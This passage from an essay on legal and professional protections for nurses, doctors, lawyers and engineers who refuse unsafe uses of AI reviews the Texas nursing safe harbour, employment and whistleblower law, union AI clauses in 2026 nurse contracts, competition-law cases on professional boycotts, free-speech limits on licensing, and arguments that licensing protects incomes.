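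Judging by the game, a code should probably also bind colleagues. Otherwise a manager can get around one nurse's refusal by giving the same six patients to another nurse. The rule should therefore forbid anyone else to accept the assignment unless something relevant has changed, such as the number of staff or the patients' test results. This would not require every nurse to stop work, and it would avoid some of the legal risk of a joint refusal, which competition law may treat as an illegal boycott when independent businesses organise it.

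A licensing board can promise not to act against the licence of a nurse who refuses, but it usually cannot save her job. That takes the employer's agreement, a union contract or a court willing to enforce the promise. The board can still help by warning licensed managers that punishing her would put their own licences at risk, as the British nursing code does.

No professional body in medicine, law, teaching or engineering appears to have adopted a rule for AI with all five elements. Existing statements, such as the American Medical Association's policy on liability and the American university professors' request for a right to opt out, include some of these elements but give practitioners no procedure to follow during a shift or a class.

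Under Texas's "safe harbor" rule, a nurse who believes that an assignment would breach her duty to a patient can say so in writing before she starts. A committee of nurses then reviews the request, normally within 14 days. In most cases she can take the assignment in the meantime without risking her licence, and the law forbids her employer from retaliating. The rule wasn't written with AI in mind, but a nurse could use it when software sets her workload. However, the committee reviews her particular assignment, so the next nurse may get the same one unless the hospital also changes the software.

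## Employment law, union contracts and rules on ownership

A nurse who refuses an unsafe assignment can lose her job even if her licensing board supports her, because most American employees work at will. Their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law or contract provides otherwise. A professional who refuses an unsafe use of AI is therefore protected only if a law or contract covers the refusal. Such exceptions matter less in Britain, where employees have general protection against unfair dismissal once they have worked for an employer long enough.

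### When a professional code counts as public policy

In 1975 Grace Pierce was the only doctor on a team at Ortho Pharmaceutical that was developing a liquid drug for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop. After a directive from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the existing formula. She objected that this would violate the Hippocratic oath. Her manager took her off the project, and she resigned because she believed the company was demoting her.

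In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court assumed that Ortho had dismissed Dr Grace Pierce because she opposed further research on a drug. It held that employees can sue if their dismissal is "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy". The policy may come from statutes, regulations or court decisions and, "in certain instances", from a professional code. A code that serves only the profession's own interests would probably not count. The court distinguished a profession's recognised code from an employee's personal morals, which give no right to keep the job.

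Pierce still lost, without a trial. She had called saccharin controversial, not dangerous, and accepted that her manager was entitled to his opinion. Ortho could not test the drug on people until the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed its plans, so her work could not yet have harmed anyone. The court also found the oath's promise to do no harm too general to forbid this research. One judge dissented, pointing to more detailed codes on medical experiments, such as the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, but Pierce had cited none of them. An engineer or doctor who objects to an AI tool should therefore name the exact rule that using it would break.

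Under *Pierce*, an employee has to establish three things:

- A specific law, decision or code provision expresses a clear public policy.
- The work they refused would have violated that policy.
- The employer dismissed them because they refused.

According to the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, the judge decides whether the policy is clear enough. The employee must then convince the jury that the dismissal more likely than not violated it.

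Two earlier cases that the New Jersey court discussed show that employees dismissed for refusing an instruction have a stronger claim when a specific rule supports the refusal. A Colorado nurse lost her job after refusing to cut her staff's overtime because she thought the cut would endanger patients. Her claim failed because the nursing statute she relied on contained only general principles. In New Jersey, an X-ray technician said her employer had dismissed her for refusing to insert catheters. The law barred technicians from doing so, and the judge let her case proceed.

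A nurse who refuses to take six patients because software has left the ward understaffed is in a similar position to the Colorado nurse, unless her state limits how many patients a nurse can be assigned. A doctor at a Californian insurer who refuses to sign batches of AI-recommended denials without reading them is in a better position. California's law on insurance denials requires her to consider each patient's history, and the state's courts have allowed claims like Pierce's since 1959. In some states even a clear case may fail. In 1977, Alabama's supreme court rejected the claim of a hospital employee who said she had lost her job for refusing to falsify medical records.

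### A lawyer's contract with the firm

New York's courts do not recognise a general claim for wrongful dismissal, but they have made a small exception for lawyers. The New York Legal Ethics Reporter describes how an associate named Wieder asked his firm to handle the purchase of his apartment. The colleague who took on the work neglected it and lied about it. Wieder wanted the firm to report the colleague to the disciplinary committee. The firm declined and offered to cover Wieder's losses if he did not report the colleague himself.

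Wieder alleged that the firm then dismissed him for insisting. In 1992 New York's highest court allowed him to sue for breach of contract, as the ABA Journal's *Ethical but Unemployed* recounts. The court reasoned that when a firm hires an associate, both sides understand that they will practise "in accordance with the ethical standards of the profession". Lawyers must report serious misconduct by other lawyers, so a firm that punishes an associate for doing so undermines the purpose of the job. Wieder therefore had to show that a duty bound both him and the firm and that the firm had dismissed him for trying to fulfil it, but he did not need to point to a public policy set out in a statute.

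This reasoning works best when the employer belongs to the same profession. In 2003 the same court refused to extend it to a doctor in the medical department of *The New York Times*, who said the newspaper had dismissed her for refusing to hand over employees' medical records without their consent. In 2012 it also ruled against a hedge fund's compliance officer who had objected to the chief executive's trades.

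The exception to at-will employment has grown slightly within law firms. In *Connolly v Napoli, Kaiser & Bern, LLP* (2006), a New York trial judge called it narrow but, according to the New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Associate At-Will Exception Extended to DR 1-102*, applied it to an associate who said he had refused to help his firm conceal misconduct over an injury claim. An associate could make a similar argument after refusing to file a brief they know contains invented citations, but not after refusing to rely on AI contract summaries that the firm has checked only by sample, because the ABA's ethics committee accepts such checks for some work.

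### Whistleblower statutes

Whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report wrongdoing, and some also protect people who refuse to take part. The employee usually has to show that they reasonably believed the employer was breaking the law, that the statute covers their report or refusal, and that the employer retaliated because of it.

New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act, passed in 1986, after *Pierce*, is one of the more generous whistleblower laws. Licensed health professionals may object to or refuse to take part in patient care that they reasonably believe violates a law or "any professional code of ethics". They can rely on the code without persuading a judge that it expresses public policy. They can refuse without reporting to anyone first, but before going to a public agency they must generally give a supervisor written notice and a chance to correct the problem.

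New York protects health workers who refuse to take part in improper care only if they suspect that it breaches a law or rule in a way that endangers the public or a particular patient. The worker must normally have told a supervisor first. A nurse who ignores an AI recommendation without telling a supervisor might therefore lose the statute's protection, even if ignoring it was right for the patient. Britain's whistleblowing law similarly gives more protection to workers for disclosing a problem than for refusing to take part in it.

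Laws on AI have so far done little for professionals who use it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at companies that develop the most powerful models, but its new protections cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They do not cover, for example, a nurse at a hospital that buys one of these models.

Whistleblower protection is broader under the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered reports of breaches of the Act, including reports by staff of organisations that only use AI. For example, an employee could report software that infers workers' emotions, which the Act mostly bans in workplaces. But the duties on high-risk systems, such as exam-marking software, do not start until December 2027, so a teacher worried about that software has few breaches to report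 yet.

A general whistleblower statute can protect users of AI even if the AI law has no whistleblower clause of its own. California's statute forbids employers to punish an employee for refusing to take part in a violation of state or federal law, so it should protect a doctor who refuses an insurer's order to break the state's rules on AI and insurance denials. But courts protect a refusal only if the order was actually unlawful, while an employee who reports an order needs only a reasonable belief that it was. A cautious doctor would therefore report the order as well as refuse it.

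### The Texas safe harbour, step by step

Texas has a procedure that a nurse can use during a shift, before anybody has dismissed her. It applies at employers with at least eight nurses, four of them registered nurses. Under the Texas Occupations Code's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025), she needs a reasonable factual or legal basis for thinking that an assignment breaches her duty to a patient. The Texas Board of Nursing's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain the steps:

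1. Before starting the work, she tells her supervisor in writing that she is invoking safe harbour. The note gives the time and place, who made the assignment, and briefly why she objects. If a patient needs her urgently, she can say this aloud, and the supervisor writes it down for both of them to sign.
2. Before going home, she submits a fuller account that describes the staff and resources available and, if possible, cites the nursing rule at stake.
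3. A committee reviews the request. At least three-quarters of its members are nurses, and only registered nurses vote on a registered nurse's case. Nobody with power over her job may sit on it, and her supervisor may appear only as a witness.
4. The committee reports to the chief nurse within 14 days of the request. The chief nurse then has 48 hours to tell the nurse the result and whether the hospital accepts it.

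Meanwhile the nurse may do the work without risking discipline by the licensing board. The Texas Board of Nursing's *BON Safe Harbor Resources for Facilities* (2020) states that this protection lasts until 48 hours after she learns the result. Her protection against retaliation by the employer does not expire. Neither protects her from a lawsuit if a patient is harmed.

A nurse may also refuse the work outright. Under the Texas Occupations Code's *Protection for Refusal to Engage in Certain Conduct*, she must say when she refuses that the work would violate nursing law or the board's rules, or would be grounds for reporting her. If the committee later finds that she was wrong, her employer can punish the refusal without violating that section. Another section of the code gives physician assistants a similar right.

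The Texas Occupations Code's *Retaliatory Action* section entitles a nurse who suffers retaliation to her actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, and to her legal fees. If she has lost her job, she also gets back pay and either reinstatement or three months' severance pay. She has to prove that the employer punished her for the request or refusal, but the law presumes this if the punishment came within 60 days, and the employer can rebut the presumption. Licensing agencies can also fine whoever retaliated up to $25,000.

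### Using the safe harbour against software

Suppose a Texas hospital's staffing software assigns a nurse six patients, two of them just out of surgery. The nurse has to name on the form the person who made the assignment. Since the statute applies when the employer asks her to do something, she would name the supervisor who passed the assignment on. The duty to a patient also includes "administrative decisions directly affecting a nurse's ability to comply", which seems to cover a workload that the hospital let software set. She should attach the software's output and the two patients' observation schedules so that the committee can see why one nurse could not do all the checks.

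She would probably still have to look after all six patients that night. The board expects nurses to accept an understaffed assignment while they wait, because the supervisor usually has some reasonable basis for it. They should refuse at once only if the work would be criminal or unprofessional, or if they lack the basic skills. The procedure therefore mostly protects nurses who comply under protest, and does less for the patients on that shift unless the supervisor finds more staff.

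If an AI alert triggers a doctor's standing order for a nurse to treat a patient, for instance by drawing blood for suspected sepsis, the nurses on the committee cannot decide whether the order is medically reasonable. The medical staff or medical director makes the final decision on that point. A nurse who thinks an alert is false would have to convince doctors, who may have chosen the alert system themselves.

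The committee's proceedings are also confidential, and courts generally cannot obtain its records. This encourages nurses to speak openly, but if committees at ten hospitals found the same fault in one program, nurses at an eleventh probably wouldn't hear of it. The licensing board can ask for the records, so it could collect the findings and publish them without names.

### The nurses' contracts of 2026

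Union contracts can bind an employer before anyone has been harmed or dismissed. Most also require just cause for dismissal, and if the union takes a case to arbitration, the employer has to prove that cause. But arbitrators usually expect workers to obey an order first and file a grievance (a formal complaint under the contract) afterwards, unless the order is illegal or dangerous. A clause that gives nurses the right to override AI is valuable because disagreeing with the software could otherwise be treated as insubordination.

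Such clauses were among the terms that ended a large nurses' strike in New York. The strike began at three hospital systems on 12 January 2026, and about 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified three-year contracts on 11 February, according to Fortune (2026). Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a similar proposal and stayed on strike until later that month. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), said the Montefiore and Mount Sinai agreements included safeguards against AI for the first time. It had also agreed "model AI language" with four hospitals that mainly serve poorer patients, according to NYSNA's *Four NYC Safety-Net Hospitals Reach Tentative Agreements on a New Contract*.

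Montefiore's contract contains two protections for nurses. The first lets them use their clinical judgement to override AI decisions about patient care, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Nurses Say They Have A Tentative Deal To End Nearly Month-Long Strike* (2026), which cites documents that the news site Gothamist obtained. The second concerns jobs and working conditions. Hughes's *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (2026) reports that if "artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing, or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, the hospital must meet the union to "avoid those impacts".

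To use the override clause, a nurse must show that AI produced the decision and that her own judgement was clinical and reasonable. The clause would help a nurse who distrusts a sepsis alert, but not one whose job no longer exists.

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract on 26 October, after 99 per cent had voted to authorise a strike. Their union represents about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners at the hospital. According to *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026), the contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, "to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment". The hospital's owner welcomed the contract for its pay and benefits and did not mention AI. Linking AI to staffing ratios makes sense, because an arbitrator can check a ratio more easily than a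 claim that software undermined a nurse's judgement.

Teachers' unions could bargain for similar clauses, such as a right to change any mark that software proposes. Teachers arguably need such clauses more than nurses do, because teachers' codes and licences protect few of their decisions.

### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

A dispute soon tested Montefiore's new clause. The hospital employed 12 utilisation review nurses, who examined patients' records and showed insurers that the care was medically necessary. In May it gave them 45 days' notice. Their jobs ended on 12 July, and the work went to a contractor, Datavant.

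NYSNA says that AI replaced the nurses and that Montefiore broke the contract by not meeting the union first. A senior vice-president at Montefiore called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading". According to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026), the hospital describes the Datavant product as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. In Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026), one of the nurses says that managers had said Datavant was not AI. She had heard that someone would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart to send them to the insurer, but not whether that would be a nurse or a machine.

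According to Hughes, Montefiore's executives also say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply. If an arbitrator accepts this argument, a hospital could avoid the clause by outsourcing the work and not asking how the contractor does it. The union has to prove that AI caused the loss of staff, but the contractor holds the evidence. A better clause would cover software that contractors use, require the hospital to find out what that software is, and presume it is AI if the hospital cannot say.

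The nurses have since filed a second grievance because they suspect managers of doing some of the work that the contract reserves for union members, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026), which draws on reporting by the magazine Labor Notes. That claim may be easier to prove, because it does not depend on what counts as AI. No ruling on either grievance has been reported. The contract also lets the 12 nurses use their seniority to claim other jobs at the hospital, though some are retiring instead.

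Even if the union wins on the AI clause, it may not save the jobs, because the clause only requires a meeting. An arbitrator might order back pay or reinstatement, but Montefiore could argue that it would have made the same decision after a meeting. Unions therefore have reason to seek talks before a hospital signs with a vendor. Kaiser Permanente and its unions have negotiated over how to work together on AI, and *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) found that participants understood "inception" differently. The difference matters if one side thinks a project begins when managers first consider a tool and the other thinks it begins when staff start using it.

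### Who may own a practice

Some rules try to prevent conflicts between profit and professional duty by barring lay owners. Many American states ban the corporate practice of medicine, which broadly means that only doctors may own a medical practice or control how it treats patients. A lay owner who profits from quick appointments might push doctors to see more patients than is safe. Most of these states make exceptions, often for hospitals, and the ban generally does not protect nurses.

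Investors commonly use a management company to get around rules that require doctors to own medical practices. A doctor formally owns the practice, while the company runs the premises, billing, staff and software under a long contract. Sometimes the contract also lets the company replace the doctor who owns the practice.

The AMA opposed such arrangements in a policy it adopted in June 2026. According to Memphis Medical News' *AMA Strengthens Opposition to Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2026), the association wants practising doctors to own a majority of each practice and to have the final say over clinical decisions and any operational decisions that affect care. It also opposes confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses that stop doctors from reporting unsafe conditions. Without such a clause, a doctor could more safely tell colleagues elsewhere how often an AI tool has failed. The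 policy does not bind investors, but some states have passed similar laws. Since January 2026, California has barred private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with doctors' professional judgement, including by deciding how many patients a doctor must see in a given time.

Ownership rules are stricter for lawyers. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4 bars people who are not lawyers from owning any part of a law firm, with few exceptions. Arizona dropped its version of the rule in 2021, and England has allowed lay owners since the Legal Services Act 2007 took full effect. English firms with lay owners must still have a lawyer responsible for compliance, so that the regulator can hold someone to account.

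These rules apply to a vendor's software only in some cases. A company that sells a diagnostic tool to a clinic owns no part of the clinic, and the doctors can ignore the tool or cancel the contract. But if a management company chooses the tool, sets its thresholds and penalises doctors who override it, the company controls treatment much as it would by giving the doctors orders. California's law also forbids investors to control the choice of medical equipment. That might include diagnostic software, but courts would have to decide.

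Rule 5.4 also bars anyone who "recommends, employs, or pays" a lawyer from directing the lawyer's judgement. An ordinary software vendor does none of these, because the lawyer pays the vendor. The rule probably would cover an online platform that sends clients to lawyers and requires the lawyers to follow its AI's advice. It probably would also cover an insurer that pays for a client's defence and lets its software decide which arguments the lawyer should spend time on. For both professions, a sensible test is whether the professional can override the software and replace it without the owner's permission.

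### Speed, cost and coverage

A nurse facing six patients tonight needs a faster remedy than a lawsuit. Pierce resigned in June 1975, won in a lower appeal court, and then lost in the New Jersey Supreme Court in July 1980. Wieder waited more than four years to learn that he could sue at all.

| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | Speed | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal law | Employees in states that allow the claim; in New York, mainly law firm associates | A clear public policy or shared professional duty, and dismissal because of it | Years | A lawyer's fees, perhaps out of any award |
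| Whistleblower statutes | Varies; often health workers | A covered report or refusal, usually with a reasonable belief that the employer broke the law, and retaliation | Months or years | A lawyer's fees, which some statutes let winners recover |
| Texas safe harbour | Nurses at all but the smallest employers | A reasonable basis for the objection | Protection at once; a finding in 14 days | Paperwork, unless the employer retaliates |
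| Union contract | Workers the union represents | A breach of the contract; in dismissals, the employer usually has to show just cause | Weeks to more than a year | Usually covered by union dues |
| Ownership rules | Mainly doctors and lawyers | Lay control of professional judgement | Depends on the regulator | Little, but usually no compensation |

The Texas procedure is the quickest, but a union contract can do more to change the software, because the union can bargain over every shift at once. A nurse who has both options could invoke safe harbour first and then ask the union to file a grievance about the staffing system. American labour law also protects most private-sector employees who act together over working conditions, even without a union. This protection excludes supervisors, including some senior nurses.

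An engineer who designs products for an American manufacturer may have none of the faster options, because such engineers often have no licence or union and no law restricts who may own the company. An engineer who refuses to approve a design produced by AI is best protected if the design would violate a specific safety regulation and the engineer made a written report before refusing.

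## Competition law, government override and professional self-interest

Labour and employment law mostly protects people who have an employer, but many doctors, lawyers, dentists and engineers run their own businesses. If a whole profession agreed not to use an AI tool that it considered unsafe, the agreement could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competing professionals are not exempt just because they sincerely believe they are protecting the public.

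### Engineers who would not quote a price

The leading case concerns the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics board wrote the opinion on AI-assisted groundwater plans. From 1964 its code barred members from quoting a price before the client had chosen an engineer. If a client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw. The government sued in 1972. The society replied that price competition would lead engineers to skimp on design work and produce unsafe structures.

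In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether low bids lead to dangerous bridges. Courts judge such agreements by whether they promote or suppress competition. Congress decides whether competition is good for the public, and it had already decided that it is, so the justices called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". They added that an exception for dangerous work would also have to cover cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts.

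Under the ruling, each engineer could still decide alone not to quote a price until they understood the job, and the society could ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the society preferred, but that did not entitle competing engineers to impose the same policy on every client.

By the same reasoning, an engineering society could not forbid its members from charging less for AI-assisted designs on the grounds that cheap designs are unsafe. The rule that engineers must direct the work they seal is much easier to defend, because engineers can still compete on price and because states have made the rule law.

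### Dentists who would not send X-rays

In the 1970s, dental insurers began asking dentists for the X-rays supporting a claim so the insurers could pay for the cheapest adequate treatment. The insurers' clerks approved simple claims and passed doubtful ones to licensed dentists, who alone could recommend a refusal. California now requires a similar division of work between insurers' software and clinicians.

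The Indiana Dental Association, which represented about 85 per cent of the state's dentists, persuaded many members to pledge not to send the X-rays. When the association became less enthusiastic because it feared competition law, fewer than 100 dentists formed a federation to continue the refusal. They called it a "union", hoping the label would protect them from that law. The federation included nearly all the dental specialists around one town and about two-thirds of the dentists around another, so insurers there had to use costlier checks or give up.

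The Indiana Federation of Dentists argued that X-rays alone are a poor basis for choosing treatment, and that insurers who relied on them might refuse care that patients needed. One of its founders, however, had told colleagues in 1974 that "the name of the game is money". The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the federation in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), holding that dentists may not jointly decide that their customers don't need information the customers have asked for. The federation also had no evidence that the insurers' reviews had harmed anyone.

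The federation also claimed that clerks who read X-rays were practising dentistry without a licence. The Supreme Court held that even if this were true, competitors could not conspire to stop it. Independent dentists who jointly refused to send records to an insurer because its AI reviews claims would be in a similar legal position. Proof that the AI had harmed patients would help their case, but the Court did not say that proof of harm would be enough.

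Employees have more freedom to act collectively than independent practitioners. The nurses at Montefiore could strike and bargain over AI because American law largely exempts genuine unions from the Sherman Act. Self-employed professionals generally don't have this exemption. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against about 100 lawyers in Washington who had refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees, even though many people agreed the fees were too low.

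### A licensing board run by its own profession

A licensing board is not always safer, even though state law gives it its powers, as *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) shows. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists, and the other two were a dental hygienist and a consumer representative. When salons and shopping-centre kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and seldom about injuries. The board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters, and the cheaper providers left the market.

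The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not work in the same market. The dissenting justices thought a state agency should be immune however the state staffs it.

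The ruling also affects boards that restrict technology. In 2015 Teladoc, a company that offers medical consultations by phone and video, sued the Texas Medical Board, most of whose members were doctors, over a rule that generally required a doctor to meet a patient in person before prescribing. A federal judge blocked the rule and later refused to dismiss the case, finding that the state supervised the board too little. The legislature ended the requirement in 2017. A medical board that ordered an AI company to stop giving advice could face a similar lawsuit.

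Boards can reduce this risk by asking a court to act. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania, through its State Board of Medicine, sued the company behind the chatbot platform Character.AI for the unauthorised practice of medicine, according to McDermott's *Character flaw*. The Hastings Center describes this as apparently the first time a state medical board has gone to court over an AI chatbot under a medical practice act. A judge will decide whether the company must stop, whereas the North Carolina dentists in effect made that kind of decision themselves.

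### Lawful and unlawful ways to act together

| Action | Likely position under US competition law |
|---|---|
| One clinic decides not to use an AI tool | Lawful |
| Competing clinics agree not to use it | Risky, even if they believe it is unsafe |
| A nurses' union strikes over it | Generally lawful |
| An association publishes test results and advice that members may ignore | Generally lawful |
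| An association lobbies for a ban | Lawful, even if the ban would raise members' incomes |
| A board run by practitioners orders a vendor to stop | Risky without active state supervision |
| The legislature, or an agency independent of the profession, bans the tool | Lawful |

A professional code that forbids members to take over an assignment after a colleague refuses an unsafe order would be safest under competition law as part of a union contract or a supervised agency's rules. If competing practices adopted it privately, it could resemble the Indiana dentists' pledge.

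European Union law gives professional bodies somewhat more freedom to restrict competition. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's highest court considered a Dutch bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the court upheld it because the bar could reasonably think it necessary for lawyers to remain independent and keep clients' secrets. In 2024 the same court refused to extend this reasoning to minimum fees set by Bulgaria's bar. A European bar might therefore be able to defend a rule against giving clients' files to an AI vendor, but not one that kept the price of AI-assisted work high.

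### When advice counts as free speech

A rule that satisfies competition law may still violate the First Amendment, because professional advice often consists only of words. If a law restricts speech because of its content, American courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. If the law is neutral about content, they apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

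Upsolve, a nonprofit, wants to train volunteers who are not lawyers, such as the South Bronx pastor John Udo-Okon, to advise New Yorkers whom creditors have sued. The state provides a one-page form for answering these suits, but some of the boxes use terms such as "laches" that few defendants understand. Both sides in Upsolve's lawsuit against the state agree that telling a particular person which boxes to tick would break the state's law on unauthorised legal practice. In 2022 a federal judge barred the state from enforcing that law against the project while the case continued.

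The Second Circuit overturned that order in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). It agreed that legal advice is speech but found the licensing law neutral, because it applies equally to people who advise creditors and those who advise debtors. The trial judge then applied intermediate scrutiny and dismissed the case (Kaplan (2026), in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James*). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) quotes his reasons at length. He found that Upsolve could publish its entire training guide, and that the state restricted only advice to a specific person about that person's own case. Whether Upsolve's volunteers would give good advice was irrelevant, since the law had to suit everyone who might offer such advice.

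On 30 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the appeals court's ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). The case has since returned to the Second Circuit. Shapiro's *Amicus Brief* describes the question there as whether the state needs evidence that Upsolve's advice harms anyone.

Under these rulings, a website could explain every defence to a debt claim, but a chatbot that asked about the user's own debt and recommended which boxes to tick would resemble Upsolve's volunteers. Proving that the advice was accurate might not help its maker much. But the maker could make an argument that Upsolve could not. Kaplan stressed that anyone can advise clients after qualifying, or after two semesters of law school if an approved, lawyer-run programme supervises them. Software can do neither, so the law is closer to a ban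 on its advice. The maker would first have to persuade a court that a chatbot's output is protected speech, or that users have a right to receive it.

The day after it turned Upsolve away, the Supreme Court ruled on what licensed professionals may say. Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor's gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who offers only talk therapy, challenged the law. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Gorsuch (2026) held for eight of the nine justices that the law favoured one viewpoint when applied to her conversations, so the lower courts should have used strict scrutiny. He wrote that calling talk a "treatment" did not turn it into conduct, and he rejected Colorado's comparison to ordinary licensing because licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, not opinions.

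*Chiles v. Salazar* (Barnett and Blackman, 2026) reprints parts of the other opinions in the case. Justice Kagan agreed with the result but thought that a law restricting health professionals' speech without favouring a viewpoint would be a harder case. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that states must be able to forbid harmful treatments even when the treatment is talk, because in medicine "we insist upon competence, not debate". The majority's best answer was that psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder, and on Jackson's approach a state could then have punished counsellors who disagreed.

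After *Chiles*, a rule about who may give advice is legally safer than a rule about which opinions they may express. Illinois's ban on AI therapy applies regardless of the software's output, so it probably raises the question Kagan left open. A medical board would face more legal risk if it disciplined doctors for telling patients to trust an AI's diagnosis but not for telling them to distrust it.

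Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* makes the more alarming argument that strict scrutiny now threatens discipline and malpractice claims over bad advice. This seems exaggerated for malpractice, because Gorsuch distinguished claims in which a patient proves that a breach of duty caused an injury. But Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin (2026) report in *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* that litigants are already testing how far the decision goes.

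### Governments that overrule the profession

Governments can also take away powers they have given to a professional body. Utah's waiver for prescription renewals, still in use in November 2026, shows how little say a medical board may have. The board had no veto, and state officials said the law did not require them to consult it, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*. When the board protested by letter, the Utah Department of Commerce added in a footnote to its reply that the board could issue such letters only through public meetings.

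The Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238) would go further than Utah by letting AI prescribe with federal and state approval. A medical board could not block a system that had both approvals, but a state legislature could. The bill has been before the House since January 2025 and will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

Doctors are lobbying in the other direction, which competition law allows. Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, asked a section of the American Medical Association to support model laws against using AI in place of a doctor to prescribe or manage care. The proposal cites a rival model law from the Cicero Institute, a Texas policy group, that would create an autonomous AI provider.

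The federal government has also tried to override state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Congress had passed no general law overriding state AI rules by autumn 2026.

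The moratorium would have exempted laws that treat AI the same as anything else. An ordinary medical licensing act, which doesn't mention software, would probably have survived, while Illinois's ban on AI therapy would have been at risk. A profession that relies on its old licensing law may therefore be better protected from Congress than one that has obtained a new law on AI, though the old law is more likely to be vague about what software may do.

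### The case that reserved decisions protect incomes

Critics see many of these rules as a way to keep competitors out. If only licensed people may sell a service, they can charge more for it. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that American workers with a licence earned about 18 per cent more than similar workers without one, though some of the difference may reflect abilities that the survey did not measure. An old US Department of Justice speech lists taxidermists, weather control practitioners and installers of weather vanes among the workers states were licensing, and it is unlikely that all of them threatened public safety.

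Better evidence comes from states that changed their rules. Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that stricter limits on nurse practitioners, who can do much of a family doctor's work, raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 per cent. They found no sign that the limits reduced infant deaths or malpractice premiums, though these are crude measures of quality.

The people who lose most never become clients. Debt claims make up about a quarter of lawsuits in New York's state courts, and in 70 to 90 per cent of them the defendant never responds and loses automatically, according to the Second Circuit. Many of these claims have no merit. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. More than 70 million Americans live in areas the government considers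 short of primary care.

Upsolve's volunteers would give free advice to defendants whom lawyers mostly do not serve. The Cato Institute's *Upsolve v. James* argues that lawyers historically promoted bans on unauthorised practice to limit competition. AI strengthens this objection to the bans because it could offer such advice to everyone at very little cost. Most of these defendants have no lawyer, so a rule that judges the software against a good lawyer makes the wrong comparison. Even if the software filled in one form in ten wrongly, many people would be better off than if they had not replied to the lawsuit.

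Professional bodies also define safety in ways that suit their members. The American Medical Association wants a "qualified human" to oversee clinical decisions that AI influences. Its policy, which Tyroch reproduces, defines that person as a licensed physician, which excludes even nurse practitioners who prescribe the same drugs every day.

### What professionals can reply

A rule can raise a profession's incomes and also save lives. A 2020 study by Anderson and colleagues estimated that midwife licensing, which some American states introduced in the early twentieth century, cut deaths among mothers by 6 to 7 per cent. Mothers could not easily tell a trained midwife from an untrained one, and debtors today have similar difficulty judging legal advice. If they give a wrong answer on a court form, they may lose a defence they could have won with.

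Lawyers protecting their fees are not the only people who support such rules. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* notes that advocates for low-income consumers disagreed over Upsolve. Legal aid organisations and consumer law experts supported the state, while the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, supported Upsolve. Legal aid lawyers also belong to the profession, but they do not earn their living from client fees.

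AI companies also have a financial interest, as do insurers and hospitals that want to cut staff. If self-interest were enough to discredit a safety argument, it would discredit theirs too. A more useful test is whether the rule prevents harm that patients or clients would not otherwise avoid. A ban on AI help with the debt form does badly on this test for people who would lose by default without that help. A rule that an engineer must direct the design of a public bridge does much better, because the people who cross the bridge cannot check its design and such projects already have an engineer.

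### Separating safety from protectionism

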